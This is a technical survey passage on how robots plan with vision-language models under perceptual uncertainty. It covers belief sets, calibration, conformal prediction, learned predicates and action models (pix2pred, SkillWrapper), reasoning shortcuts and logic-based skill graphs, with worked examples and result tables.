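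The condition is also hard to meet. Since θ can't exceed 1, the errors across all facts must add up to less than 1. In a household scene with 218 possible facts and θ = 0.9, the average error has to be below about 0.004. Two null answers break the condition, because each contributes an error of 0.5. The true state may well still be in the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this when two things are hidden.

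### Repeated looks and calibration

A second result shows that the errors shrink as the robot looks repeatedly at an unchanging scene. After finitely many looks, δ falls below θ and the plan works from the true state. The number of looks needed depends on how often each fact is visible and on a margin γ. For example, the formula gives 28 looks for 218 facts and θ = 0.9, if every fact is visible in at least half the images and its correct truth value gets a probability of at least 0.6 (γ = 0.2).

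This assumes what Azran and colleagues call "weak calibration", meaning that for every observation and every fact, the VLM gives the correct value a probability at least γ higher than the incorrect one. They describe this as weaker than error-free yes/no grounding, but for visible facts the two are equivalent, because rounding the probability to "yes" or "no" would always give the right answer. The assumption therefore excludes systematic misperception, as in one of their test images, where the VLM mistook a radio behind the gripper for a book in the robot's hand. If the VLM gives a true fact a probability of 0.3 in every image, three observations lower the belief in that fact to about 0.07.

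The update rule also treats every answer as new evidence. If two looks at the same photograph each return 0.8, the rule combines them into a belief of 0.94, although the second look added no information. Ten looks raise the belief above 0.999999. A robot has much the same problem when it stands still or sees a shelf from nearly the same place after each action.

In its ordinary sense, *calibration* means that probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the facts given a probability of 0.8 are true. Azran and Keren calibrate the VLM's raw probabilities with Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve on labelled images. In their tests with GPT-4.1 and θ = 0.9, the set contained the true state in 93% of the scenes with blocks (averaging about 4 states per set), 86% of the household scenes (about 1,039 states) and 78% of the scenes with groceries (about 27 states). With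 Gemma 4 E2B, a much smaller model, the set contained the true state in only 44% of the scenes with blocks. So although θ measures how much probability the belief assigns to the set, the share of real scenes in which the set contains the true state can be far lower.

Treating facts as independent seems to do limited damage. In a simulation by Azran and Keren, a single shared cause, such as bad lighting, corrupted a group of facts together. The sets of possible states grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size but still contained the true state in 84 to 98% of cases, whereas the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%. However, the simulation used correct probabilities for each individual fact, so it doesn't cover a VLM that is confidently wrong.

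RoVLaP also has a safety theorem, with the same weakness. Under the theorem, RoVLaP is less likely to take an unsafe action than a planner that starts from the most likely state, by at least θ minus that state's probability. In the example where that probability is 0.504 and θ = 0.7, the guaranteed reduction would be 0.196. These probabilities are calculated from the belief, so they are only as accurate as the belief. The proof also counts the single-state plan as unsafe in every other state, though such a plan will often work in several of them.

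### Results on household and tabletop tasks

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on the household tasks of ViPlan after removing the hidden facts that the simulator used to supply. All three methods used GPT-4.1.

| | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, VLM-as-planner | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Success, yes/no grounding | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Success, RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
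| First plan valid, yes/no grounding | 40.0% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| First plan valid, RoVLaP | 66.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Planner calls per trial, yes/no grounding | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Planner calls per trial, RoVLaP | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The paper doesn't state the number of trials. The smallest numbers that fit all the percentages are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard tasks, compared with 25 per level in the original benchmark. If those counts are right, RoVLaP solved 27 of 38 tasks and yes/no grounding solved 9. The overall difference is large, but with only 9 hard tasks, each one changes the success rate at that level by 11 percentage points.

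The reason for RoVLaP's gain is less clear. If the gain came only from planning for several starting states, RoVLaP's first plans should have been valid more often, but this was true only on the simple tasks. On the other tasks, the benefit probably came later, from combining several views and from not replanning every time an answer changed.

The choice of tasks may also matter. Azran and colleagues left out the task families on which the conformant planner sometimes ran forever, for technical reasons and not because of the scores. A robot in a kitchen would still have to handle such tasks.

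Azran and Keren's later experiments are much larger, with 1,200 block problems and 600 grocery problems. Their system looks for the largest set of the most likely states that one plan can cover. Plans made from the single most likely state succeeded on 17% of the block problems and 71% of the grocery problems. Covering more states raised success to 32.6% and 80.0%, while a planner that knew the true state solved 100% and 95%. The constraints were essential, since with a weaker set, success on the blocks was 16.2%, no better than planning from one state. The probabilities also have to be informative. Gemma 4 31B went from 35.0% to 84.1% on the blocks, but the two smallest Gemma models stayed near 10% on the groceries with either method.

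### Planning to look again

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence, so it can't include a step like "look into the cup, and clear it away if it is empty". *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) allows such steps by treating each fact as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown, instead of giving it a probability. The planner also has actions for finding out unknown facts. When planning, it treats "observe whether the cup is empty" as two actions, one for each result, and picks the one with the result it needs. If the robot then observes the other result, the system plans again.

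This takes far less computation than reasoning over distributions, and the method can handle drawers and lids that a conformant planner might find no plan for. But the planning model treats every observation as correct. After the robot looks, a low-confidence "yes" from the VLM counts as a known fact, just as the 60% guess about the shelf did.

Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, keep a confidence score for each relation and use it to decide when the robot should look again. If the score is below a threshold, the robot moves closer or pushes an obstacle aside. In simulated stacking, with 50 trials for each of three goals, the system succeeded 94%, 90% and 88% of the time. Wu and Yu also prove a bound on how planning converges, but it depends explicitly on the calibration error, so a badly calibrated network invalidates it.

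### Soft logic

Another approach uses truth values or probabilities within the logic instead of choosing a set of states. Two systems from the 2010s started much of this work. Logic Tensor Networks give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, so that a network can learn from logical rules by gradient descent. In DeepProbLog, neural networks supply the probabilities of facts to a logic program, which computes the probability of a conclusion.

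Soft truth values and probabilities mean different things. If "the fridge is open" has a truth value of 0.6 and "and" is computed by multiplication, then "the fridge is open and not open" gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In a probabilistic logic, its probability is zero because no possible state makes it true. A soft truth value can therefore be useful for learning without measuring how often a statement is true.

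*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) applies the idea to planning. In its version of Blocksworld, the state is a set of numbers for how strongly the system believes that each block rests on each other block or on the table. The degree to which block c is clear is the product of (1 − belief) over every block that might be on it. If b is on c with belief 0.9 and d is on c with belief 0.2, then c is clear to degree 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A move changes the state only to the degree that the block and its destination are clear, so moving c now would barely change the state. The system adjusts its preferences among moves by gradient descent until three simulated steps bring the state as close as possible to the goal. It then carries out the moves and repeats the process.

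Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so an error in the final state can also be used to adjust the network that read the image. With blurred images, this raised the number of problems solved from 59 to 83 out of 100. The risk is that an adjustment can make the goal easier to reach without making the reading of the image more accurate, so Wei and AbdAlmageed add a penalty to keep the network close to its original reading.

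On 600 standard Blocksworld problems, Wei and AbdAlmageed's system produced 596 valid plans and none with an impossible action. The other four plans missed the goal, as did 22 of 55 plans for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The system avoids impossible actions partly by turning its preferences into legal moves and running them against the real symbolic state, so this result can't be credited to the soft logic alone. Gradient descent can get stuck, so the system may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Wei and AbdAlmageed leave partial observability to future work.

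### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It needs n labelled examples from the same source as the future ones. Each example gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user accepts. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

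With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the rank is 90. If the 90th score is 0.65, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. The planner then treats a fact at 0.8 as true. For the top shelf, both "clear" (0.6) and "not clear" (0.4) remain, so the planner has to treat the fact as unknown. The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, because a poor model leaves more answers in the set.

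That figure is an average over all questions. If questions about open doors are rare, the sets could miss the truth on every one of them and still reach 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (Nag, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing a separate threshold for each type of object and relation. It accepts a 5% error rate for objects and 10% for relations, and multiplies 0.95 by 0.90 to get a bound of 0.855 for a whole triplet such as "cup on table". But a triplet has two objects, and the errors may be correlated. A bound that allows for both is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.80.

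Covering a whole state is harder still. By the same reasoning, to cover all 218 facts of the household scene with 90% probability, the method may miss each fact at most about 0.05% of the time, which requires at least 2,179 labelled examples. Researchers have so far applied the method to smaller questions. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) builds a set of image regions that may show the requested object, and the robot confirms them one at a time. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds sets of possible next actions, for which it needs sample tasks with known correct plans.

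All of this requires the labelled examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Labelling images from one kitchen and then using the robot in another breaks that condition. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) notes that the guarantee depends on exchangeability and that robots have to work despite such changes.

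The method could also calibrate RoVLaP's θ. For each labelled scene, one would add up the probabilities of all states at least as likely as the true one, then choose a θ at least as large as this sum in 90% of the scenes. The set would then contain the true state at least 90% of the time in new scenes of the same kind. Azran and Keren list such calibration as future work.

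## Learning the predicates and the action model

In the planning systems described so far, a person wrote the predicates and the action model, and the neural network only predicted which facts were true. That person had to foresee that pick(x, y) requires is-open(y), and a new gripper or skill can make such preconditions wrong. An agent could instead learn the predicates, and the preconditions and effects of its actions, from experience. A valid plan is then only as reliable as what the agent learned. The predicates have to capture the distinctions that matter to the robot's actions, and each one has to mean what its name suggests.

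### Which symbols a robot needs

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) assumes that a robot already has some *skills*, motor programs such as "pick up the key", and works out which symbols the robot needs to plan with them. Each skill has an *initiation set*, the set of all low-level states (combinations of positions, joint angles and so on) from which it can run. A symbol names a set of low-level states and comes with a test for whether the current state is in that set. For example, is-open(fridge) names all the states in which the fridge door is open, whatever the rest of the kitchen is like. Joining two symbols with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, and "or" gives the union.

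This turns plan checking into a calculation with sets. Let Z₀ be the set of states the robot might be in at the start. The first skill is certain to run if Z₀ lies inside that skill's initiation set. Running the skill from every state in Z₀ gives a new set, Z₁, which must lie inside the second skill's initiation set, and so on to the end of the plan. The calculation uses only the starting set, the initiation sets and the sets of outcomes. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives the general result that symbols that can represent the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions are both necessary and sufficient for planning.

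In their example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. The task might take place on a small grid, on a much larger grid, or in a real room with a robot arm. If the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and turning it, the same four true-or-false variables are enough in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. A bigger room makes the skills harder to build but doesn't require any new variables.

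The right vocabulary depends on what the robot can do, and a natural description of the scene may not supply it. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) tested a planner in a simulated burger kitchen. They gave it the true facts, expressed in the simulator's own eight predicates, which together describe every possible state. It still solved only 22% of the harder problems. The skill Pick works only on an object with nothing on top of it, but none of the eight predicates expressed that condition, so the planner kept trying to pull objects from the bottom of stacks. The facts about what rests on what presumably contained the information, but a precondition that is a plain list of facts can't express "for every y, y is not on x".

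Konidaris and colleagues' method produces symbols that a planner can use. In a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional low-level state, an off-the-shelf planner solved the resulting PDDL problem in a few milliseconds. A real robot learned symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One of them represented a cupboard door being open, which had to be true before the robot could take out a bottle. For skills with uncertain outcomes, the method replaces sets of states with probability distributions over states, so the symbols can be used to compute the probability that a plan succeeds.

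But these symbols have no variables, so what the robot learns about one cupboard door doesn't carry over to the next. Konidaris and colleagues left the extension to predicates for future work. Yang and colleagues also point out that people often can't read such symbols. A VLM can help with both problems by proposing predicates with variables and English names.

### Choosing predicates from demonstrations

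The system *pix2pred*, which Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present in *From Pixels to Predicates*, learns from a handful of demonstrations by a person. Each demonstration is a series of pictures with the name of a skill between one picture and the next. The person also supplies the list of objects, a short description of each (such as "blue mop"), and the few predicates needed to state the goals. The system then works as follows:

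1. A VLM looks at each demonstration and proposes facts that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms. For a burger task it might propose cooked(patty1), grilled(patty1) and uncooked(patty1).
2. A program replaces the objects with variables, so that cooked(patty1) becomes cooked(x), and deletes duplicates. In most of the tasks, this leaves more than 100 predicates.
3. The VLM labels the resulting facts as true, false or unknown in every picture. "Unknown" counts as false.
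4. A hill-climbing search adds one predicate at a time. At each step it learns an action model with each remaining candidate, and keeps the candidate that most improves a score for how efficiently a planner could solve the demonstrated tasks. It stops when the improvement becomes too small.

Without the last step, the system solved no test tasks in the simulations, because it fitted its actions too closely to the few demonstrations. Letting the VLM choose a small set of predicates itself also gave worse results. In the burger tasks, it picked useful predicates such as cooked(x) and chopped(x), but also redundant and inconsistently labelled ones such as raw(x) and available(x).

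To learn an action, the system groups together all the recorded uses of a skill that changed the same facts, apart from the names of the objects. Those changes become the effects, and the facts that held before every use in the group become the preconditions. Suppose a robot has taken an apple from the fridge and a cup from a cupboard:

| Before pick(apple, fridge) | Before pick(cup, cupboard) | Precondition learned |
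|---|---|---|
| at(fridge) | at(cupboard) | at(y) |
| is-open(fridge) | is-open(cupboard) | is-open(y) |
| inside(apple, fridge) | inside(cup, cupboard) | inside(x, y) |
| hand-free | hand-free | hand-free |
| is-cold(fridge) | | |

The result has the same preconditions as the hand-written pick. If the robot had only used the fridge, is-cold(y) would have stayed in the list, and the planner could not plan to take anything out of a cupboard. More varied demonstrations remove such accidental preconditions. A true precondition holds before every success, so it stays in the list as long as the vocabulary includes it and the VLM labels it correctly. In the simulations, Athalye and colleagues kept any fact that held in at least 80% of a group, so that a few wrong labels would not remove a true precondition.

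With ten demonstrations or fewer, some accidental patterns in the demonstrations end up in the learned action model. Athalye and colleagues print the model for one of their tasks, making juice with a cold-press juicer. It lets the robot put a container under the waste outlet only if the container is plastic, so a planner using the model would never put a glass cup there. It also requires the juicer's lid to be closed before a cup may go under the juice outlet.

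The printed model for cleaning up a table has the more dangerous fault. This is its action for lifting an object x off a table t, in plain words:

| Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| the hand is empty; x is on t | the hand is empty; x is on t | the robot holds x; *nothing is on t* |

In this model, picking up any one object clears the whole table. If a cup and a book are on the table and the eraser is on the floor, the planner can put the cup in the bin, pick up the eraser and wipe. The plan is valid under the model, but the robot wipes into the book. The demonstrations probably never showed a table with two objects on it. If the robot looks again after each step, the VLM may detect the book, but checking the plan beforehand can't reveal the problem.

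### Results on a real robot

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, after six demonstrations of the cleaning task and ten of the juice task. They compared it with a VLM that saw the same demonstrations and planned directly. Each kind of test had three starting states.

| | Cleanup: pix2pred | Cleanup: direct | Juice: pix2pred | Juice: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
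| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

These figures count correct plans, not completed runs. The advantage is largest where the robot has to combine parts of different demonstrations. For the first new cleaning goal, for instance, it has to wipe the table and then put both the eraser and an object from the floor in the bin. The direct planner never produced a correct plan for this goal. None of the five cleaning tests seems to have exposed the fault in the lifting action. The test with more objects only involved putting them in a bin, with no wiping afterwards.

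In simulation, pix2pred did well on burger tasks of up to 30 steps. About half began with the robot already holding something, which never happened in the demonstrations. The direct planner tried to pick up the next object without putting the first one down. Pix2pred's search had kept a predicate for an empty hand, and its planner put the object down first.

All the failures on the real robot came from predicates that the VLM evaluated incorrectly at test time. In the juice task, the VLM could not determine whether a cup stood under a given outlet, however the predicate was named, so the team marked and labelled the two regions on the table. Shakey's builders had painted their boxes for much the same reason. Spot's gripper is outside its cameras' view, so the predicates for holding an object and having an empty hand were provided in advance. People also had to bind names to objects by listing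 the relevant objects for each new task and describing them unambiguously, and all of those objects had to be in view.

### Inventing predicates from failures

Successful demonstrations never show what happens when a robot reaches into a shut fridge. SkillWrapper, a system by Yang and colleagues, has the robot try its skills and learn whether each attempt succeeded. The system starts with skills and typed objects but no predicates or action model.

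GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills to try. The system prefers sequences that its current model expects to contain a useful mix of successes and failures, and sequences with pairs of skills that the robot has rarely tried one after the other. It then looks for two kinds of contradiction in the record:

- **Preconditions.** The model predicts success for two attempts at the same skill, but one of them failed. If the vocabulary has only inside(x, y) and hand-free, for example, reaching into an open fridge and reaching into a shut one look identical, although only one works.
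- **Effects.** A successful and a failed attempt at the same skill changed exactly the same facts. With no predicate for peanut butter on bread, spreading it successfully changes nothing in the state, and neither does failing to spread it.

When it finds such a pair, the system shows the VLM the two situations and asks for one new predicate that tells them apart. It then relearns the actions with the candidate predicate, and keeps it if the new model gets enough of all the recorded attempts right (the threshold was 60% in simulation and 50% on the real robots). Most new predicates came from contradictions about preconditions. The second kind of contradiction matters for skills like spreading, because no other skill in the test depended on whether the bread had peanut butter on it.

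Yang and colleagues ran the system five times in the simulated burger kitchen. The test had 20 easy problems (up to seven steps), 20 hard ones (up to fifteen) and 10 impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists.

| | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
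| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper, sequences chosen at random from the VLM's proposals | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| Predicates proposed in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| VLM planning directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| SkillWrapper, random skills | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The comparison with the batch version is the most informative, because that version explored in the same way but asked the VLM for predicates without giving it a contradiction to resolve. It ended up with too many predicates, and its actions had so many unnecessary preconditions that they seldom applied. SkillWrapper had a milder form of this problem. In one case, a single unnecessary predicate for being on the cutting board split the data into groups too small to rule out accidental preconditions.

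The last row shows why the score on impossible problems can't be judged alone. A robot that tries skills at random rarely gets a patty onto the stove with its hand free, so it never learns to cook. It labels impossible problems correctly because it can plan almost nothing, and an empty action model would also score 100% on them.

A real Franka arm learned in three small set-ups, each with only some of the objects, and then had to plan with all five together. It recognised 66.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 46.7% for the expert's actions.

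### Sound and complete models

Yang and colleagues want a learned model to be sound and complete, and each of the two faults in pix2pred's printed models violates one of these properties. A model is *sound* if every plan made with it has the predicted results when the robot carries it out, so the lifting action that clears the whole table makes a model unsound. A model is *complete* if it contains a plan for every problem that the robot's skills can solve. The requirement for plastic cups makes a model incomplete.

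Yang and colleagues derive soundness and completeness from a third property, correctness. A model is *correct* if, for every skill, it exactly captures the low-level states from which the skill succeeds and those that count as a successful outcome. Their Proposition 1 is that any correct model learned by SkillWrapper is sound and complete. It is sound because, when the preconditions of a plan's first action hold, the robot is in a state from which the skill succeeds, and the learned effects give the next state. The same argument then applies to each later action. The model is complete because each step in any sequence of skills that reaches the goal starts in a state from which the skill succeeds, so the model must include an action that applies there.

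This assumes that the same skill from the same state always has the same outcome, that the robot can see the whole scene, and that it can tell whether a skill succeeded. (Another system, ExoPredicator, deals with changes that the robot doesn't cause.) The soundness guarantee also covers only *effect-unambiguous* plans, which never pass through a state where two versions of an action apply and predict different effects.

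SkillWrapper's own model for the Franka arm breaks that last condition. It has two versions of "pick". One applies whenever the gripper is empty, and its only effect is that the robot holds the object. The other applies to an object on a clean plate, and also records that the object has left the plate. When a bowl is on a clean plate, both apply. If the planner uses the first version, the model predicts that the bowl is in the gripper and still on the plate. The expert's actions for the same robot have the same overlap, which may partly explain why both models accepted some impossible tasks.

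The definition of "correct" may also be too weak. Suppose the vocabulary includes a predicate for clean objects, and the robot has put both clean and dirty mugs on a clean table, but only dirty mugs on a dirty table. No mug became clean or dirty, so the learned action changes only the mug's location. The model is right about when the skill works and, if success just means that the mug is on the table, about what counts as success. But when the robot puts a clean mug on the dirty table, the mug gets dirty while the model still lists it as clean. Any later step that needs a clean mug then fails, even though the model met the definition and only one version of the action applied.

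Two further theorems describe what SkillWrapper learns. The first shows that once the system has resolved every contradiction, its model agrees with every recorded attempt. The second shows that the model's average error on new attempts tends to zero as the robot practises more. The second theorem requires the VLM to label every fact correctly, and it gives little information about the error after a realistic amount of practice, because its bound depends on how many different models the system could have learned. For the Franka arm, with six predicates of at most two arguments and five objects, the paper's formula allows 3^(6 × 5²) = 3¹⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, actions per skill, and it requires an even larger number of practice sessions. The real robot learned its model from three rounds of about 15 attempts each.

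The labels also contained errors. On the Franka arm, GPT-5 classified four of the six learned predicates correctly every time, but was only 60% accurate on whether the gripper was empty and on what it was holding. Those two predicates caused all the planning failures, and they nearly always failed together because their meanings are closely linked. The errors all involved one object, a sponge, possibly because its colour was too close to that of the background. In a small test with the camera closer to the objects, GPT-5 classified all six predicates correctly. On a second robot, which had two arms, average accuracy was 98.5%, and most of the planning failures came from one predicate, whether the knife had peanut butter on it.

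Writing some predicates as programs can reduce the number of answers needed from the VLM. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each predicate as a short piece of Python code, which can query a VLM about the image and compute with the answers. For instance, clear(x) could return true if no other block y satisfies on(y, x). Since the stronger VLMs in ViPlan had trouble with "clear" but not with "on", this definition should help, and it would prevent the two predicates from contradicting each other. As Yang and colleagues describe it, VisualPredicator needs goal predicates and training tasks to start from, and it was tested only in simulation.

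### Right answers from wrong predicates

A learned model can fit all the evidence and still contain a predicate with the wrong meaning. Suppose the eraser is the only blue object in all six cleaning demonstrations. The VLM might propose both is-eraser(x) and is-blue(x). (Athalye and colleagues give IsColorGreen as an example of a predicate that a VLM proposes.) If the VLM labels them correctly, the two predicates are true of the same object in every picture, so they lead to the same actions and the same score. If the VLM recognises colours more reliably than erasers, the search will select is-blue, because it favours predicates with consistent labels. In a new room with a white eraser and a blue book, the planner will then produce a plan to wipe the table with the book, and that plan will pass every check.

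Pix2pred's search chose the predicate IsEraser, which the VLM evaluates using what it learned about the word in pretraining. A network trained from scratch on these demonstrations lacks that background. Even if a person names its predicate "is-eraser", the network may learn to detect blue objects, and the plan will still read "wipe the table with the eraser".

A network can learn to report the wrong facts and still get every training answer right. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They study systems in which a network turns an image into facts and fixed rules turn the facts into an answer, while the training data contain only the images and the right answers. In one of their examples, a car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian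 gets every answer right. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights, the ambulance drives on towards the pedestrian because the network reports a red light instead.

A scene can contain only a red light, only a pedestrian, both, or neither, and the network assigns each of these four kinds of scene one of the same four descriptions. When neither is present, the network has to report "neither", because any other description would make the car stop unnecessarily. For each of the other three kinds, any description except "neither" correctly makes the car stop. The network can therefore describe the scenes in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways with perfect training accuracy, but only one of them is correct.

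| What the training data contain | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Only whether the car should stop | 27 |
| Also whether an ambulance should stop | 4 |
| Car answers, plus the true facts for scenes with only a light or only a pedestrian | 3 |
| The true facts for every kind of scene | 1 |

The second row shows the remedy of training on several tasks that use the same facts. With the ambulance's answers included, the network has to identify pedestrians correctly, and the four remaining readings differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. Neither task depends on that difference, but a third might. The last two rows show the remedy of labelling some of the facts by hand, which is reliable but brings back some of the manual work that learning was meant to avoid.

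Marconato and colleagues analyse both remedies, along with others, and conclude that shortcuts are hard to deal with. In a follow-up, *BEARS* (2024), they leave the shortcut in place and try to make the system's confidence reflect it. They train several networks that all give the right answers but differ as much as possible in the facts they report. Where the networks disagree, the data haven't settled what the predicate means, and the system reports low confidence. In their experiments, this lowered confidence in the facts that shortcuts affected and helped identify which examples a person should label. A planner that works with probabilities, such as RoVLaP, could use that lower confidence, but one that takes only a list of true facts could not.

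Another remedy is to let the robot experiment. If it tries to wipe the table with the blue book and fails, SkillWrapper requests a new predicate because its model can't distinguish this failure from a success. This works only if the robot happens to try a blue object that isn't an eraser and detects that the table is still dirty.

When labelling demonstrations, pix2pred gives the VLM its previous answers and the name of the skill that has just run, starting from the second picture. It then prompts the VLM to write down the expected changes before describing the picture. Athalye and colleagues found that this made the labels much more accurate. But the VLM can then infer from the name "Pick" that the robot is holding the bun, even if nothing in the picture shows it. In the demonstrations that inference is always right, because every skill succeeded. If the robot's grip slips, the same inference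 produces a false "yes" in the check after the action, which is supposed to catch the failure.

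## Agent skills as graphs of logical tests

A planner works out a new sequence of actions for each task. An agent that fetches things every day could instead keep a reusable program that tests for whatever differs between kitchens. *Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction (NSI), which writes such programs from a few recorded runs and expresses their tests as formulas of first-order logic.

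### Variables, "there exists" and "for all"

A program meant for many kitchens can't mention apple-1, because the next kitchen may have an apple-7 or no apple at all. It has to ask whether there is any apple in the fridge. First-order logic expresses this with a variable and a quantifier:

∃x (inside(x, fridge) ∧ is-apple(x))

This reads "there exists an x such that x is inside the fridge and x is an apple". The other quantifier, ∀, means "for all". For example, ∀y ¬on(y, x) means that nothing is on top of x, which had to be true before SkillWrapper's burger robot could pick x up.

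A robot also has to identify which apple to pick up. In NSI, `select_one(x, formula)` returns an object that satisfies the formula, and `select_all` returns every such object. For example, a program can run `item = select_one(x, inside(x, fridge) ∧ is-apple(x))` and then `pick(item, fridge)`.

Over a finite list of objects, all of this comes down to loops and lookups. If the objects are apple-1, cup-1 and milk-1, the first formula is equivalent to

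(inside(apple-1, fridge) ∧ is-apple(apple-1)) ∨ (inside(cup-1, fridge) ∧ is-apple(cup-1)) ∨ (inside(milk-1, fridge) ∧ is-apple(milk-1)).

To check "there exists", a computer goes through the objects, looks up the facts about each one and stops at the first success. To check "for all", it stops at the first failure. So for a fixed list of objects, anything we can prove with quantifiers we could also prove with a longer formula without them. Quantifiers are still useful because they let us use the same short formula in every kitchen.

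Planners face the same choice with action models. Most replace the variables with objects in every possible way before they search, and *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) notes that this can make the problem exponentially larger. Others keep the variables and find the objects that fit the current state. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) describes two approaches to this, one of which uses database techniques.

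Quantifiers can mislead when the list of objects comes from perception. A "for all" statement about an empty list is true, because no object makes it false. If the robot hasn't opened the fridge and the robot's state lists nothing inside, "everything in the fridge is clean" evaluates to true.

### The parts of a skill

A skill in NSI consists of parameters (such as the type of item wanted), a language model that updates the symbolic state, and a graph that determines the actions.

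NSI's test environments describe everything in text. When the agent reads "On the dresser 1, you see a book 2 and a mug 1", the language model returns a list of facts to add (the agent's new location and the two facts about what the dresser holds) and a list to remove (the old location). STRIPS uses similar add and delete lists, but it takes them from an action model before the action happens, while NSI's language model derives them from the observation afterwards. Because NSI has no action model, it can't predict the state that an action will produce.

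The graph has five types of node, which share a memory for variables:

| Node | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bind | Stores an object, or a list of objects, that satisfies a formula |
| Test | Evaluates a formula and follows the "yes" or the "no" arrow |
| Loop | Goes through a list one object at a time |
| Act | Sends one action to the environment |
| End | Reports success, or failure with a reason |

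A conventional program follows the arrows. The language model updates the facts after each action but doesn't choose the branch, so the same facts and variables always lead to the same next action. *HiSkill* (2026) also stores skills as a graph, but gives the relevant part to a language model, which decides what to do.

Shao and colleagues describe their system as "inventing" the nodes. It does this by combining predicates from a short list that people wrote in advance for each environment. Unlike pix2pred and SkillWrapper, it doesn't propose new predicates.

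### The apple task as a graph

Suppose the kitchen also has a cupboard, and nobody has told the robot where the apple is. A classical planner would find no plan, but a graph can include a search. This one is in NSI's style, with the parameters wanted = apple and places = [cupboard, fridge]:

| No. | Type | Content | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop | for each place r in places | 2, or 11 when the list runs out |
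| 2 | Act | go to r | 3 |
| 3 | Test | is-closed(r) | yes: 4, no: 5 |
| 4 | Act | open r | 5 |
| 5 | Test | ∃x (inside(x, r) ∧ is-type(x, wanted)) | yes: 6, no: 1 |
| 6 | Bind | item = select_one(x, inside(x, r) ∧ is-type(x, wanted)) | 7 |
| 7 | Act | pick item from r | 8 |
| 8 | Act | go to the table | 9 |
| 9 | Act | place item on the table | 10 |
| 10 | End | success | |
| 11 | End | failure: no x found in places with is-type(x, wanted) | |

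If the cupboard is open and holds a cup, and the fridge is shut and holds the apple, the run goes like this:

| Node | Result | Change to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r = cupboard | |
| 2 | The robot sees an open cupboard with a cup | adds at(cupboard), is-open(cupboard), inside(cup-1, cupboard) |
| 3, 5 | no, no | |
| 1 | r = fridge | |
| 2 | The robot sees a closed fridge | adds at(fridge), is-closed(fridge); removes at(cupboard) |
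| 3 | yes | |
| 4 | The robot opens the fridge and sees an apple | adds is-open(fridge), inside(apple-1, fridge); removes is-closed(fridge) |
| 5 | yes | |
| 6 | item = apple-1 | |
| 7, 8, 9 | The robot carries the apple to the table | ends with at(table), on(apple-1, table) |
| 10 | success | |

If the fridge were open, node 3 would return "no" and the robot would skip node 4. If neither the cupboard nor the fridge held an apple, the loop would end and node 11 would return a message that no x in either place satisfies is-type(x, apple). NSI passes this message to a language model that plans the next step, which might be to search somewhere else. But the message describes only the list of facts, so it would be the same if the language model had overlooked an apple among twenty other items in the fridge.

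The order of the nodes matters too. In NSI's household prompt, is_open and is_closed are separate predicates, and each becomes true only when an observation includes it. Before the robot reaches the fridge, the state contains neither. If missing facts count as false, a graph that tested is_closed(fridge) from across the room would get "no", and the robot would never open the door.

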